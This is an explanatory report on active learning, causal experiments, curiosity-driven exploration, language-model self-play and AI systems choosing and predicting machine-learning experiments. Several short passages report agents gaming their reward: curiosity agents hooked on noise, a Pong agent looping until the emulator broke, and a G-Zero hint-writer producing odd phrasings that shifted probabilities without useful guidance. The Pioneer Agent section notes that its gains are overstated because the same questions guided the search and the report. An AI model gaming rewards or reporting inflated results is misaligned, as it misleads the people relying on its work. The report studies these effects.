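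Earlier work left open the most general kind of noise, where the best possible rule may lie outside the set of classifiers the learner can produce. For difficult classifiers, the best guarantee contained an extra factor, such as the disagreement coefficient, that could cancel the whole saving in labels. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed that factor from the largest term of the bound. Every set of classifiers now has a guaranteed saving in the noisy case, by a factor tied to the best achievable error rate, v. The saving is modest for very noisy problems because the lower bound of v²/e² still holds. When v is 0.1, the guaranteed saving can't exceed about tenfold.

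### Tests on real data and language models

Langford and Schapire simulated active learning on many existing datasets by hiding the labels and revealing only those the learner requested. Active learning typically beat passive learning, but the margin depended on how carefully they chose the method's settings. A team starting a new project has few labels to tune those settings with, so it might not get the same margin.

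For language models, researchers have more often studied data selection, where a program picks training examples from a pool that already has answers. This is weaker than active learning because the program usually picks everything at once, without reacting to what the model has learned. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared popular ways of selecting instructions and answers for fine-tuning. The methods often failed to beat a random sample consistently when the data, the budget or the test changed. Running a selection method could also cost more than fine-tuning on everything.

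Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found a method that beat random selection and many that didn't. For each of seven tasks, from arithmetic to open-ended chat, they picked 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on them. A random sample balanced across the pool's sources scored 41.1 on average. The best method, RDS+, scored 50.5. It converts each example into the model's internal numerical representation and picks the examples most similar to a few samples of the target task.

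Picking the examples that the model predicted worst scored only 30.4, far below random selection. An example can be hard to predict because it is garbled or mislabelled, rather than because the model has much to learn from it, and a larger pool contains more of these bad examples. The method scored 34.2 when it chose from only 200,000 examples. RDS+, by contrast, improved from 46.4 to 50.5 with the larger pool.

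Some of the advantage of RDS+ comes from starting with samples of the test task, which random selection doesn't have. Its benefit also varied widely between tests. The score rose from 16.5 with balanced random data to 33.9 on grade-school arithmetic problems, but only from 45.3 to 47.5 on a broad test of factual knowledge. The knowledge test may depend more on what the model learned in pretraining, which 10,000 examples can hardly change.

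Google's method for catching unsafe ads adjusted to what the model had learned, and preference training can do the same. In preference training, a language model writes two answers to a prompt, a person or another model judges which is better, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The learner can choose which pairs of answers to submit for judgment.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest savings from this. The usual approach collects all the judgments first, trains a reward model to predict them, and then trains the language model to earn high predicted rewards. Asghari and colleagues instead updated both models after every 64 judgments. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers. The reward model included 100 small networks that each predicted which answer the judge would prefer, and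 software sent the judge the pair on which their predictions varied most. When a prompt asked whether a remark was positive or negative, the software chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral". The pair it ranked last gave the same answer in slightly different words.

Choosing which pairs of answers to judge, and writing fresh answers with the latest version of the model, matched with fewer than 20,000 judgments what the usual approach achieved with 200,000. Choosing the pairs doesn't account for all of this tenfold reduction, because a version that updated continuously but picked its pairs at random also did much better than the usual approach. The judgments came from another language model trained on human preferences, not from people. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million judgments, but they do so by extending the curve for the usual approach to a billion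 judgments, 5,000 times the 200,000 they collected. I would rely on the tenfold figure and treat the thousandfold one as a guess.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of selection. Both arms of the experiment updated the model continuously and differed only in how they picked the pairs. With models of up to 7 billion weights, choosing pairs gave no consistent improvement over picking them at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that pretraining has already taught these models most of what they need, and that the model's own answers vary enough for a random pair to be informative.

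But the selection rule may matter as much as pretraining. Oh and colleagues' software first chose prompts on which the model's output was uncertain, then picked the pairs of answers between which the model already had the strongest preference. A judgment on such a pair is easy to predict, so its expected information gain is small. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs on which their predictions disagreed, which is much closer to what the theory recommends. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule and say that others might behave differently.

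Choosing did help in one setting, where Gemma-2B, the most fragile of the models tested, was trained to be harmless. With random pairs and one of the judges, some training runs collapsed, which lowered the model's accuracy on standard tests by 9.6 points on average. Its accuracy barely changed with chosen pairs. Choosing data can therefore make training more reliable even where it doesn't make learning faster.

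None of these experiments comes close to the exponential saving of the cable example. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on preference training at two to five times, so their own tenfold gain is large for the field. Gains of this size are roughly what one would expect from the theory if human preferences are noisy and large models are flexible, although the theorems concern classification errors and don't apply directly to how often people prefer a model's answers.

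### What watching alone can't settle

In every case so far, the passive learner could match the active one by collecting more labels, but for some questions about cause and effect it can't, however much data it collects.

Suppose gene A is active in half of all cells, and gene B is in the same state as A in 80% of them. Both genes are then active in 40% of cells, both are inactive in 40%, only A is active in 10%, and only B is active in 10%. The cells will show this pattern whether A switches B on and off with 80% reliability or B does the same to A. Measuring a billion more cells would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which gene controls the other.

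An intervention separates them. If a biologist forces A to be active and A controls B, then B will be active in 80% of cells. If B controls A, forcing A makes no difference and B stays active in half of them. Forty treated cells are enough to tell these two results apart about 98% of the time. (A hidden third gene that controls both would also leave B at half, so the biologist would have to force B as well to exclude that.)

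Observation can settle some causal questions. If A and C each affect B independently, A and C will be unrelated across all cells, but if A affects B and B affects C, they will usually be related. The same observations would also fit a chain running from C through B to A, or B affecting both A and C. Extra knowledge, such as which gene acts first, can show which explanation is right.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary to Identify All Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) shows that if one experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂ N + 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case that many are necessary. The result assumes that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that each experiment has enough data to give a clear result. The formula gives five experiments for 16 genes and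 11 for 1,024 genes.

The logarithm appears because an experiment is informative about a pair of variables when it randomises one and leaves the other alone. If the 16 genes are numbered from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary, the first experiment can randomise every gene whose first digit is 1, the second every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on for all four digits. Any two genes differ in at least one digit, so at least one of the four experiments randomises one of them and not the other. A fifth experiment settles what remains unclear.

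If each experiment can randomise only one variable, however, the worst case takes N − 1 experiments, or 1,023 for the larger set of genes. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines showed in a companion paper in 2006 that this holds even for a learner that picks each experiment after seeing the previous results. Choosing single-gene experiments well might save time in typical cases, but it can't reduce the number needed in the worst case. The big improvement comes from equipment that can change many things at once, as it did when the tester could wire several components together.

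### Learning from a log

A similar comparison exists in reinforcement learning. Developers can let a system act and observe, or they can train it on a fixed log of actions that someone else took, which is called offline or batch reinforcement learning. Offline training is safer for a hospital or a power station, but the log may not contain the actions that matter.

Zanette (2021) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* that, for some problems, even an excellent log must contain exponentially more experience than an interactive learner needs. The log in his proof covers the best mix of situations and actions that anyone could select knowing the type of problem but not the particular case. The learner also sees the exact rewards and consequences of the logged actions, and some weighted sum of known features predicts the long-run value of every action.

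The cable example shows a milder form of the same gap. Testing a list of loads fixed in advance took about 1,000 tests, while ten adaptive tests were enough, because the list had to cover every place the cut-off could be. A log must similarly cover every possible case, while an interactive learner can use its first results to find out which case it is in. Zanette's theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that they are common. The gap may be smaller for logs of human work, since people have usually already explored the situations that matter to them.

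A system trained on fixed data can learn to experiment. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert that first tested how variables affected one another and then used what it had found to reach a goal. The agents never ran an experiment during training, but when they were later allowed to intervene, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings, and applied the same strategy to new sets of variables. Language models trained only to predict text could do something similar after reading a few worked examples of experimentation that included explanations.

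This is consistent with the results about causes and logs. The recordings taught the agents a method, but the agents still had to run their own tests to learn the new links, and someone had to carry out the recorded experiments. However, the internet contains many descriptions of experiments, so a language model could learn a good deal of experimental method from pretraining and show it only once it has tools to act with. Developers therefore can't rule out that a model is able to experiment just because other people chose all the data it learned from.

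## Curiosity as a rule for choosing what to explore

Experimental design and active learning both start from a question, such as which component is faulty or at what load a cable breaks. A reinforcement learner may start with only a reward, which may be so rare that the learner never finds it. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which an agent gives itself for novelty, surprise or learning, apart from any outside task. Curiosity in a machine usually means this kind of reward.

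### Why rare rewards are a problem

A reinforcement learning agent has nothing to learn from until it receives its first reward, so it usually starts by trying actions at random. If a reward takes ten correct moves in a row, with four options at each step, a random sequence will succeed about once in a million tries. If it takes twenty moves, the odds fall to about one in a trillion.

The usual test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and dodges traps. Its first level has 24 rooms, and its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random player picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

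Adding rewards for partial progress can backfire. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, imagines a baby who wants a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. A reward for getting closer would teach the baby to crawl to the foot of the cupboard and stretch out an arm, which never works. The baby does better to forget the sweets and spend a few months playing, because that is how it learns to walk, push chairs and climb.

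### Counting visits

The simplest intrinsic reward pays the agent for going where it has rarely been. If N(s) is the number of times it has been in situation s, the bonus is

β / √N(s)

where β sets the strength of the bonus. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. The square root is there because uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Counting visits is little help when situations hardly ever repeat. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose state and actions take 26 numbers to describe. Even if you divide each number into only ten ranges, a table of visit counts would need 10²⁶ entries.

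Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the table with a model that estimates how probable each screen image is. Let ρ be the probability the model gives an image beforehand, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same image after learning from it once. The "pseudo-count" is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one viewing raises the probability from 2% to 3%, the image was nearly new and N̂ is about 2, whereas a rise to only 2.02% gives an N̂ of about 98. An image the agent has never seen can still have a high count if it looks like familiar ones. With this bonus, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points. Most published agents had averaged close to zero.

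### Rewarding surprise

In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried rewarding an agent in proportion to its prediction errors. As he later wrote in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), this optimistically assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, made the idea work on video images with the reward

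(η/2) × ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s is the screen before the agent takes action a, and s′ is the screen afterwards. The network φ turns a screen into a short list of numbers, f predicts the next list, and η sets the scale. The double bars denote the distance between the predicted list and the actual one.

An agent that predicted raw pixels would stay interested forever in leaves moving in the wind. Pathak and colleagues instead trained φ to infer the agent's action from two successive screens. Leaves don't help with this task, so φ tends to omit them.

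The agent was tested in a nine-room maze built in the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the vest was 270 steps away, the curious agent always learned to find it, while an agent without curiosity never did. At 350 steps, the curious agent succeeded in two of three training runs. In Super Mario Bros., with curiosity as its only reward, it got through more than 30% of the first level. It then reached a pit that takes 15 to 20 exact key presses to cross. It always died there, so it never got any sign that there was something on the other side.

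A follow-up study, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. The best version outscored a random player in three-quarters of 48 Atari games, although it never saw the score during training. Another agent, trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Super Mario Bros., reached 11 different levels. Dying sends a player back to the start, which the agent can already predict, so an agent rewarded for surprise learns to stay alive. The paper partly credits the games' designers, who put new scenery where players need new skills to reach it.

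### The noisy TV

Rewarding surprise has a well-known flaw. Suppose an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, and it is in a maze with an unexplored corridor and a television. Each press of a button turns the screen black (0) or white (1) at random.

At first, both the corridor and the television surprise the agent. Each trip down the corridor improves the agent's predictions, so the reward for walking it shrinks every time. The best possible prediction for the television is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so every press of the button keeps giving a reward of 0.25. Once the corridor's reward drops below 0.25 a step, training makes the agent press the button more and walk less. It may never reach the rooms at the far end, and it keeps collecting data that nobody could learn anything from.

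Burda and colleagues put such a television in the Doom-like maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually found the goal. Pathak and colleagues had earlier filled 40% of their agent's view with static without harming its learning. The difference is that Pathak's agent couldn't affect the static. An agent that controls the channel has to keep track of the screen to work out which action it took.

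The flaw also appears without a television, in Atari tests that sometimes repeat the player's last action at random to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for prediction error kept stepping back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether one more step would carry it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity averaged 2,497.

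### Rewards that resist noise

Burda and colleagues got around this with random network distillation. They took a network f with random weights, froze it, and trained a second network f̂ to copy its output on every screen the agent saw. The reward for a screen x is

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The copy's error is high on unfamiliar screens and falls as they become familiar, so it measures novelty. Since f always gives the same output for the same screen, the copy has no randomness to predict. The agent stops getting reward from the black-and-white television once it has seen both screens often enough.

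In Montezuma's Revenge this agent averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player. One longer run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and finished it, but the agent rarely finished the level. Doing so requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones, and the novelty bonus was too small to make the agent wait. The agent also repeatedly jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because dangerous moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in its experience. In another game, Pitfall!, the method found no points.

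Random network distillation doesn't fully solve the noise problem either. Each new frame of television static can look novel. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the method did no better in a noisy maze than using no bonus, and adding memory raised the score only from 0.85 to 0.9. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) found that random network distillation still explored all of a different noisy maze, so the result seems to depend on the kind of noise.

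Information gain is a more principled reward. Houthooft and colleagues add to the outside reward

η × D_KL[ p(θ | h, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) ]

where θ stands for how the environment works, h is the agent's history, and D_KL measures how far the agent's belief about θ moved when action a led to s′. Its average over possible results is the expected information gain from experimental design. A random television soon earns almost nothing. After 100 presses the agent is fairly sure how often the screen turns white, and the next press teaches it less than a hundredth of a bit.

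The first drawback is the computation required. Updating beliefs exactly is generally infeasible for a neural network, so Houthooft and colleagues approximate it by storing an average and a spread for every weight. The second is that the reward fades quickly, roughly as 1/N, while the counting bonus fades as 1/√N. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. The fast fading that helps an agent ignore noise may also make it stop exploring before it has learned things worth knowing.

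Schmidhuber's own correction came in 1991: reward the improvement in prediction and ignore the size of the error. If e_n is the error on some activity after n observations, learning progress is

e_n − e_(n+1)

The television's error is 0.25 both before and after, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. The agent also gets no reward for an activity it has mastered. It is rewarded only for activities it is currently getting better at.

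Oudeyer describes an algorithm for robots that uses this reward. The robot sorts its possible actions and situations into regions and records how its prediction error in each region changes. It usually picks the region where the error is falling fastest, sometimes picks another at random, and splits regions as it learns to tell them apart. In a later experiment, a robot that set its own goals in a similar way could use a joystick to move a toy crane, which could push a ball. The engineers wanted the ball to move, but random movements would almost never have moved it. The robot practised moving its hand, bumped the joystick, practised with that, discovered the crane, and was moving the ball within a few hours. It spent little time on objects it couldn't control.

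Learning progress is hard to measure, though, because the agent has to practise an activity for a while before a trend shows, and slow improvement can look like none. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it for agents like theirs. An easier compromise is to estimate how much of the prediction error is unavoidable and subtract that. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), agents that did this in a simple grid world were almost unaffected by the television. The agent in *BYOL-Explore* (2022) still uses plain prediction error. It predicts its own internal summary of what comes next, and it beat both Pathak's method and random network distillation on the ten hardest Atari games for exploration.

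### Curiosity without a question

Experimental design and curiosity both use information gain, but they differ in what θ stands for. For a tester looking for a faulty component, θ is which component is faulty, while for a curious agent it is everything about how its surroundings behave. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) makes a similar distinction: active learning usually tries to learn one well-defined task quickly, while a fully autonomous system would also have to decide which tasks are worth learning, and nobody has a good definition of what makes a task worth learning.

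A curious agent can collect informative data that are of no use to anyone. In some Atari games, such as Ice Hockey, agents trained on curiosity alone scored worse than random players. When one of them controlled both paddles in Pong, it learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through background colours. This was probably a success by the agent's own reward. Schmidhuber assumed that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks, and he said he was leaving aside cases where curiosity does harm. His assumption is plausible in games, where designers have made novelty and progress coincide. It is less plausible in a chemistry laboratory, where an agent could learn an enormous number of facts that no chemist needs.

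### Bonuses for language models

Language models face the same shortage of reward when reinforcement learning trains them to reason. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that typically only the final answer earns a reward, and that a model explores mainly through randomness in how it picks each word. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them.

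Several groups have adapted the older bonuses to text. *ExTra* (2026) rewards a line of reasoning for differing from others, measured by the distance between numerical representations of the sentences. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a form of visit counting, but it has to discard irrelevant text before calculating the bonus and limit the total bonus, or the model drifts into aimless exploration.

*CDE* (2025) gives the model a bonus for answers to which it assigned low probability, but caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward because an uncapped bonus can make training unstable. But if a wrong answer scores zero, the cap is also zero, so the model gets no bonus on problems it has never solved.

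### Models that set their own tasks

A language model can also write its own exercises. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes Absolute Zero, in which one model both proposes and solves coding tasks. A computer runs each proposed program to check that it works and to get the right answer. The model earns reward for setting good tasks as well as for solving them. R-Zero does something similar with mathematics questions. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero rewards the question-setter when the solver is uncertain and penalises repetition. A related system, Agent0, adds software tools and trains on the answer that most of the solver's attempts produce, which can be wrong.

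The reward for questions that leave the solver uncertain resembles the reward for surprise and has the same weakness. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, which starts with two small networks with random weights. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and the learner predicts the programs' output one byte at a time. The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can produce such output by mixing in random bytes.

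They switched to rewarding a version of learning progress. For each output, they calculate how the learner would change its weights to predict that output better, and compare this with how its weights have changed since the halfway point of training so far. The closer the match, the higher the reward. Random bytes push the weights in directions unrelated to what the learner has learned, so the reward for them should be small.

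The learner never trained on human data, yet it got steadily better at predicting real text, images, music and speech as it used more compute. Picking programs at random from the same language worked much less well. By round 512 the generator had written programs for the Fibonacci sequence and for quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which appeared among 164 million random programs. The system needed no judge because running a program gives the correct answer with almost no compute.

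Cowsik and colleagues separate general patterns, such as copying and nesting, from facts about a particular world. Their system can generate endless examples of the patterns, but more computing can't reduce the error that comes from missing facts, because no program the system writes for itself will reveal the boiling point of ethanol. The networks also had fewer than 25 million weights, and a hand-designed generator of artificial grammars did better on text and code.

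Systems without such a reliable check have been less stable. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended requests, where no program can mark the answer. One model writes requests and hints, and is rewarded when a hint greatly changes the probability that a second model assigns to an answer. The paper reports two rounds of training. In a trial third round with an 8-billion-weight model, the second model's answers had become so short that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate training pairs. The paper attributes this partly to the hint-writer, which had found odd phrasings that shifted the probabilities a lot without giving useful guidance, a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the agent produces the noise itself.

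A model's training data needs filtering even when a computer can check the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) had one model write Python functions and another predict what they print. When the experimenters removed the filter on the training data, performance collapsed and never recovered, whichever reward they used. The same happened with an artificial language of 15 operations, which suggests that the cause wasn't specific to Python. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that self-play normally collapses when either the filter or the link between reward and reality fails.

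Keeping the tasks varied takes outside help too. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains agents to use software tools, and the model writes the training tasks itself. A model told only to write diverse tasks keeps returning to a few likely patterns, so people set the mix of subjects, the number of tools available and the number of calls per task.

### Where the gains have come from

Curiosity has produced real gains, but it hasn't yet led to open-ended improvement in any of these systems. Nearly all the gains came where feedback was easy to get. The standard training run for random network distillation used 1.97 billion game frames, which is about a year of non-stop play at the console's normal speed and almost 500 million actions. Ginkgo's robots tested about 30,000 mixtures over the whole GPT-5 project, so a curiosity bonus that needs hundreds of millions of tries is of no use in a laboratory like that.

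Oudeyer's robot is the best counterexample, since it needed only hours. But its toys were arranged so that each skill led to the next.

The language-model results are harder to interpret because the experiments were small. The reported G-Zero runs cost about $2,000 in total, and a leading laboratory could afford far better filters and many more rounds. Stronger evidence of open-ended improvement would be a system that kept improving for many rounds at something a computer can't check by running a program. G-Zero was an attempt at this, but it broke down in the third round.

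## How well AI systems now choose experiments

Self-play works best when a program can check an answer with almost no time or money. Training runs and laboratory assays take far more of both, so a system that uses them has to choose its experiments more carefully. Most published results don't show how well a system chooses, because one agent usually picks the experiment, writes the code, runs it and interprets the output. Good programming may raise the final score, or a bug may lower it, regardless of how well the agent chose the experiment.

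### Choosing without running

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from running them. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a chip widely used for AI) and sends back a report. The first model then designs the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning a model and predicting people's preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the task details secret so that no model can learn the answers beforehand.

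Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same budgets and the same model writing their code, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that reaches the best attempt's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match the expert's 40 hours of work. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123 including salary.

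Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final results, regardless of time taken, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The two measures can diverge because progress usually slows towards the end of a run. For example, if an expert spent the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model whose results are only slightly better could pass the expert's final score in half the time.

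Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it both designed and ran the experiments, and 0.84 when the two jobs were divided. Dividing the work therefore doesn't seem to hold models back much.

The models' experiments were competent but rarely original. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model compare 540 of the final submissions with the published literature. None contained a new component, and most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods and 20% followed an existing recipe. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and compute for invention, or these tasks may not require it.

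People were better at telling a real improvement from luck. Two training runs with identical settings give slightly different scores because training starts from random numbers. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure this variation, and later ignored any single improvement that was smaller. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people typically changed one thing at a time.

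All eight tasks have a clear score that the researcher can check while working, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid both the score and the scoring rule in four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, which often predicted the real score poorly. The drop could be due to chance, since it was measured on only four tasks. The experts did not attempt the tasks with the score and rule hidden, so nobody knows whether their performance would have fallen less.

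More thinking may help too. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, and it began to write numerical predictions in advance and list conditions for stopping a run early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, though the margin of error for the efficiency gain includes zero.

### Agents that train other models

An agent that has to run the experiments it chooses can fail for reasons unrelated to its choices. *AutoTrainess* gives an agent ready-made tools and rules for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. The agent has ten hours on one chip to turn a base model into one that scores well on a given benchmark. The full test covers four base models and seven benchmarks.

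With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the average score was 26.9, compared with 23.2 when the same model had only a command line. The base models started at 7.5, and the official assistants their developers made from them scored 51.1. In ten hours, the agent achieved a little under half of the developers' improvement.

AutoTrainess then removed one group of tools at a time, using a single base model. The agent scored 32.6 with all the tools, 29.1 without the data tools, 24.1 without planning and record-keeping, 24.0 without the evaluation tools and 20.2 without the training tools. With all the tools, it trained and tested a model 111 times and kept 7 improvements (6.3%). With only a command line, it kept 5 from 86 attempts (5.8%). These counts are small, but they suggest that the tools increased the number of experiments the agent ran much more than the quality of its exploration.

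In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) describe a system built by their company, Fastino Labs. A user names a task, and the agent finds data, builds a test set, trains a small model, studies the model's mistakes and tries again. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, it raised the score of a model with 3 billion weights from 5.3% to 72.6% in 11 rounds.

Most of that gain came from teaching the model to answer in the right format. The base model had been continuing the text or writing new questions instead of picking an option, and once it learned to pick one, it scored 61.3%. Training on a stronger model's worked-out reasoning and some extra data accounted for most of the rest. Each of the last five rounds lowered the score. A larger model that already scored 91.7% on the same questions gained only 1.6 points in 13 rounds. The reported gains are probably slightly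 too high, because the agent used the same held-out questions to guide its search and to report the result.

People had written much of the agent's strategy. If a model scores below 80%, the agent rebuilds the data. Between 80% and 95%, it adjusts the training settings, and above 95%, it adds two or three examples for each remaining kind of mistake. The agent undoes any change that lowers the score.

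In another experiment, Atreja and colleagues tested how much the agent's choice of data helped by giving it a log of arithmetic problems, many of them corrupted by false premises or swapped numbers. A model trained on the whole log scored 64.4%, even with every answer corrected. A model trained on the agent's selection scored 72.2%, while one trained on clean problems alone scored 71.2%. On a test of 572 questions, that last difference is about six questions and could easily be chance. So the agent was good at throwing out bad data, but there is little evidence that its selection was better than an ordinary clean dataset.

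### The price of one run

For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on language models. The experiments took 171,862 GPU-hours in total, or about 65 each. Tests of ways to run a finished model faster took about 16 GPU-hours each, while experiments with reinforcement learning on programming problems took about 400.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of one such experiment. Training a model with 486 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, takes about 45 hours on a newer chip, or roughly $640 at the rental price they use. One run is affordable, but Lin and colleagues wanted to use reinforcement learning to teach a model to propose good experiments, which requires scoring every proposal. They calculate that scoring 25,600 proposals would take 1.15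 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

### Predicting results

Agents can save money by predicting results and running only the most promising experiments. Wang and colleagues call a language model that makes such predictions a research world model. They gave Claude Opus 5 a description of a training set-up, a proposed change and sometimes the records of earlier experiments, and asked how much the change would improve the score.

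They then compared the predicted ranking of the proposals with the real one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Records from the same set-up raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.77 on average. In separate tests, records from different set-ups raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

Better predictions led to better choices. An agent that can run only 3 of 16 proposals will often miss the best one, and records from the same set-up reduced the loss from missing it by 58%. The benefit was smaller over a longer search, perhaps because an agent that starts without records soon collects some of its own. When the agent picked 24 experiments over several rounds, starting with records from the same set-up made its best improvement 15.8% larger, compared with 11.6% for records from other set-ups.

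Records of past results helped much more than extra reasoning. In one set-up, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. Across 13 language models, the worst one with records did better than the best one without them. This supports Oliver Sourbut's view that taste comes mostly from experience in a field, although here the experience is a written record that any model can read. The set-up with the best predictions used records of 320 earlier experiments, so the method is worthwhile only if many later experiments reuse those records.

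Predictions can also rely too much on what worked elsewhere. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, would improve the small model Nanochat, because similar changes had usually helped other models. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036 on the paper's error scale. Without seeing any records, Claude predicted that the variant would make Nanochat worse by 0.035, apparently because it took the existing recipe into account.

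No predictor can be perfect, because the same experiment gives different results when repeated. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this unavoidable error by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each. The best models' error was about halfway between that limit and the error of a naive guess that the score will be the same as last time. A smaller model could make such predictions with much less computation. *MLE-World*, for example, trains a model with 4 billion weights to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including whether it will crash.

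*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a small pilot experiment when existing results don't show whether an idea deserves a full one. The agent identifies the missing fact and designs the pilot to find it. On 25 machine-learning topics, it scored 0.674 out of 1, against 0.596 for the best earlier system, and used 11.4% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). About nine-tenths of the gain in score came from the part that measures whether the conclusions follow from the results. A language model did the grading, so the higher score is weaker evidence than a measured improvement would be.

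### Training a model to propose experiments

Lin and colleagues avoided most of their $16 million bill by using a research world model. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. The reward was the gain that GPT-6 Sol predicted for each proposal, using records of 100 real experiments. The size of the target model and its training data stayed fixed, so the proposals covered things like the network's design and the schedule for adjusting its weights.

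The full project used 200 real runs and cost about $56,000, including training Qwen. The $16 million figure is a somewhat unfair comparison, because it assumes 45 GPU-hours per run and the real runs averaged about 14. At 14 GPU-hours each, testing every proposal would still cost about $5 million, or 90 times the cost of the project.

Lin and colleagues then ran the trained model's proposals on tasks it had never seen. They measured the change in bits per byte, a score that is lower when a model predicts text better. On ordinary language models, Qwen's average proposal worsened the score by 0.008 before the training and improved it by 0.017 afterwards. GPT-6 Sol's proposals improved it by 0.006 on average, even with 300 experimental records to consult. The trained Qwen also did better on average with diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks rather than writing from left to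 right.

Qwen's advantage was uneven. On ordinary language models, its proposals beat those of GPT-6 Sol with records in only 52% of the situations tested, and most of the difference in the average came from one family of target models. On NanoChat, GPT-6 Sol with records won all 17 comparisons. No method improved NanoChat much, so its recipe was probably already close to the best these changes could achieve. After training, 39% of the trained model's proposals still did harm, down from 70% before.

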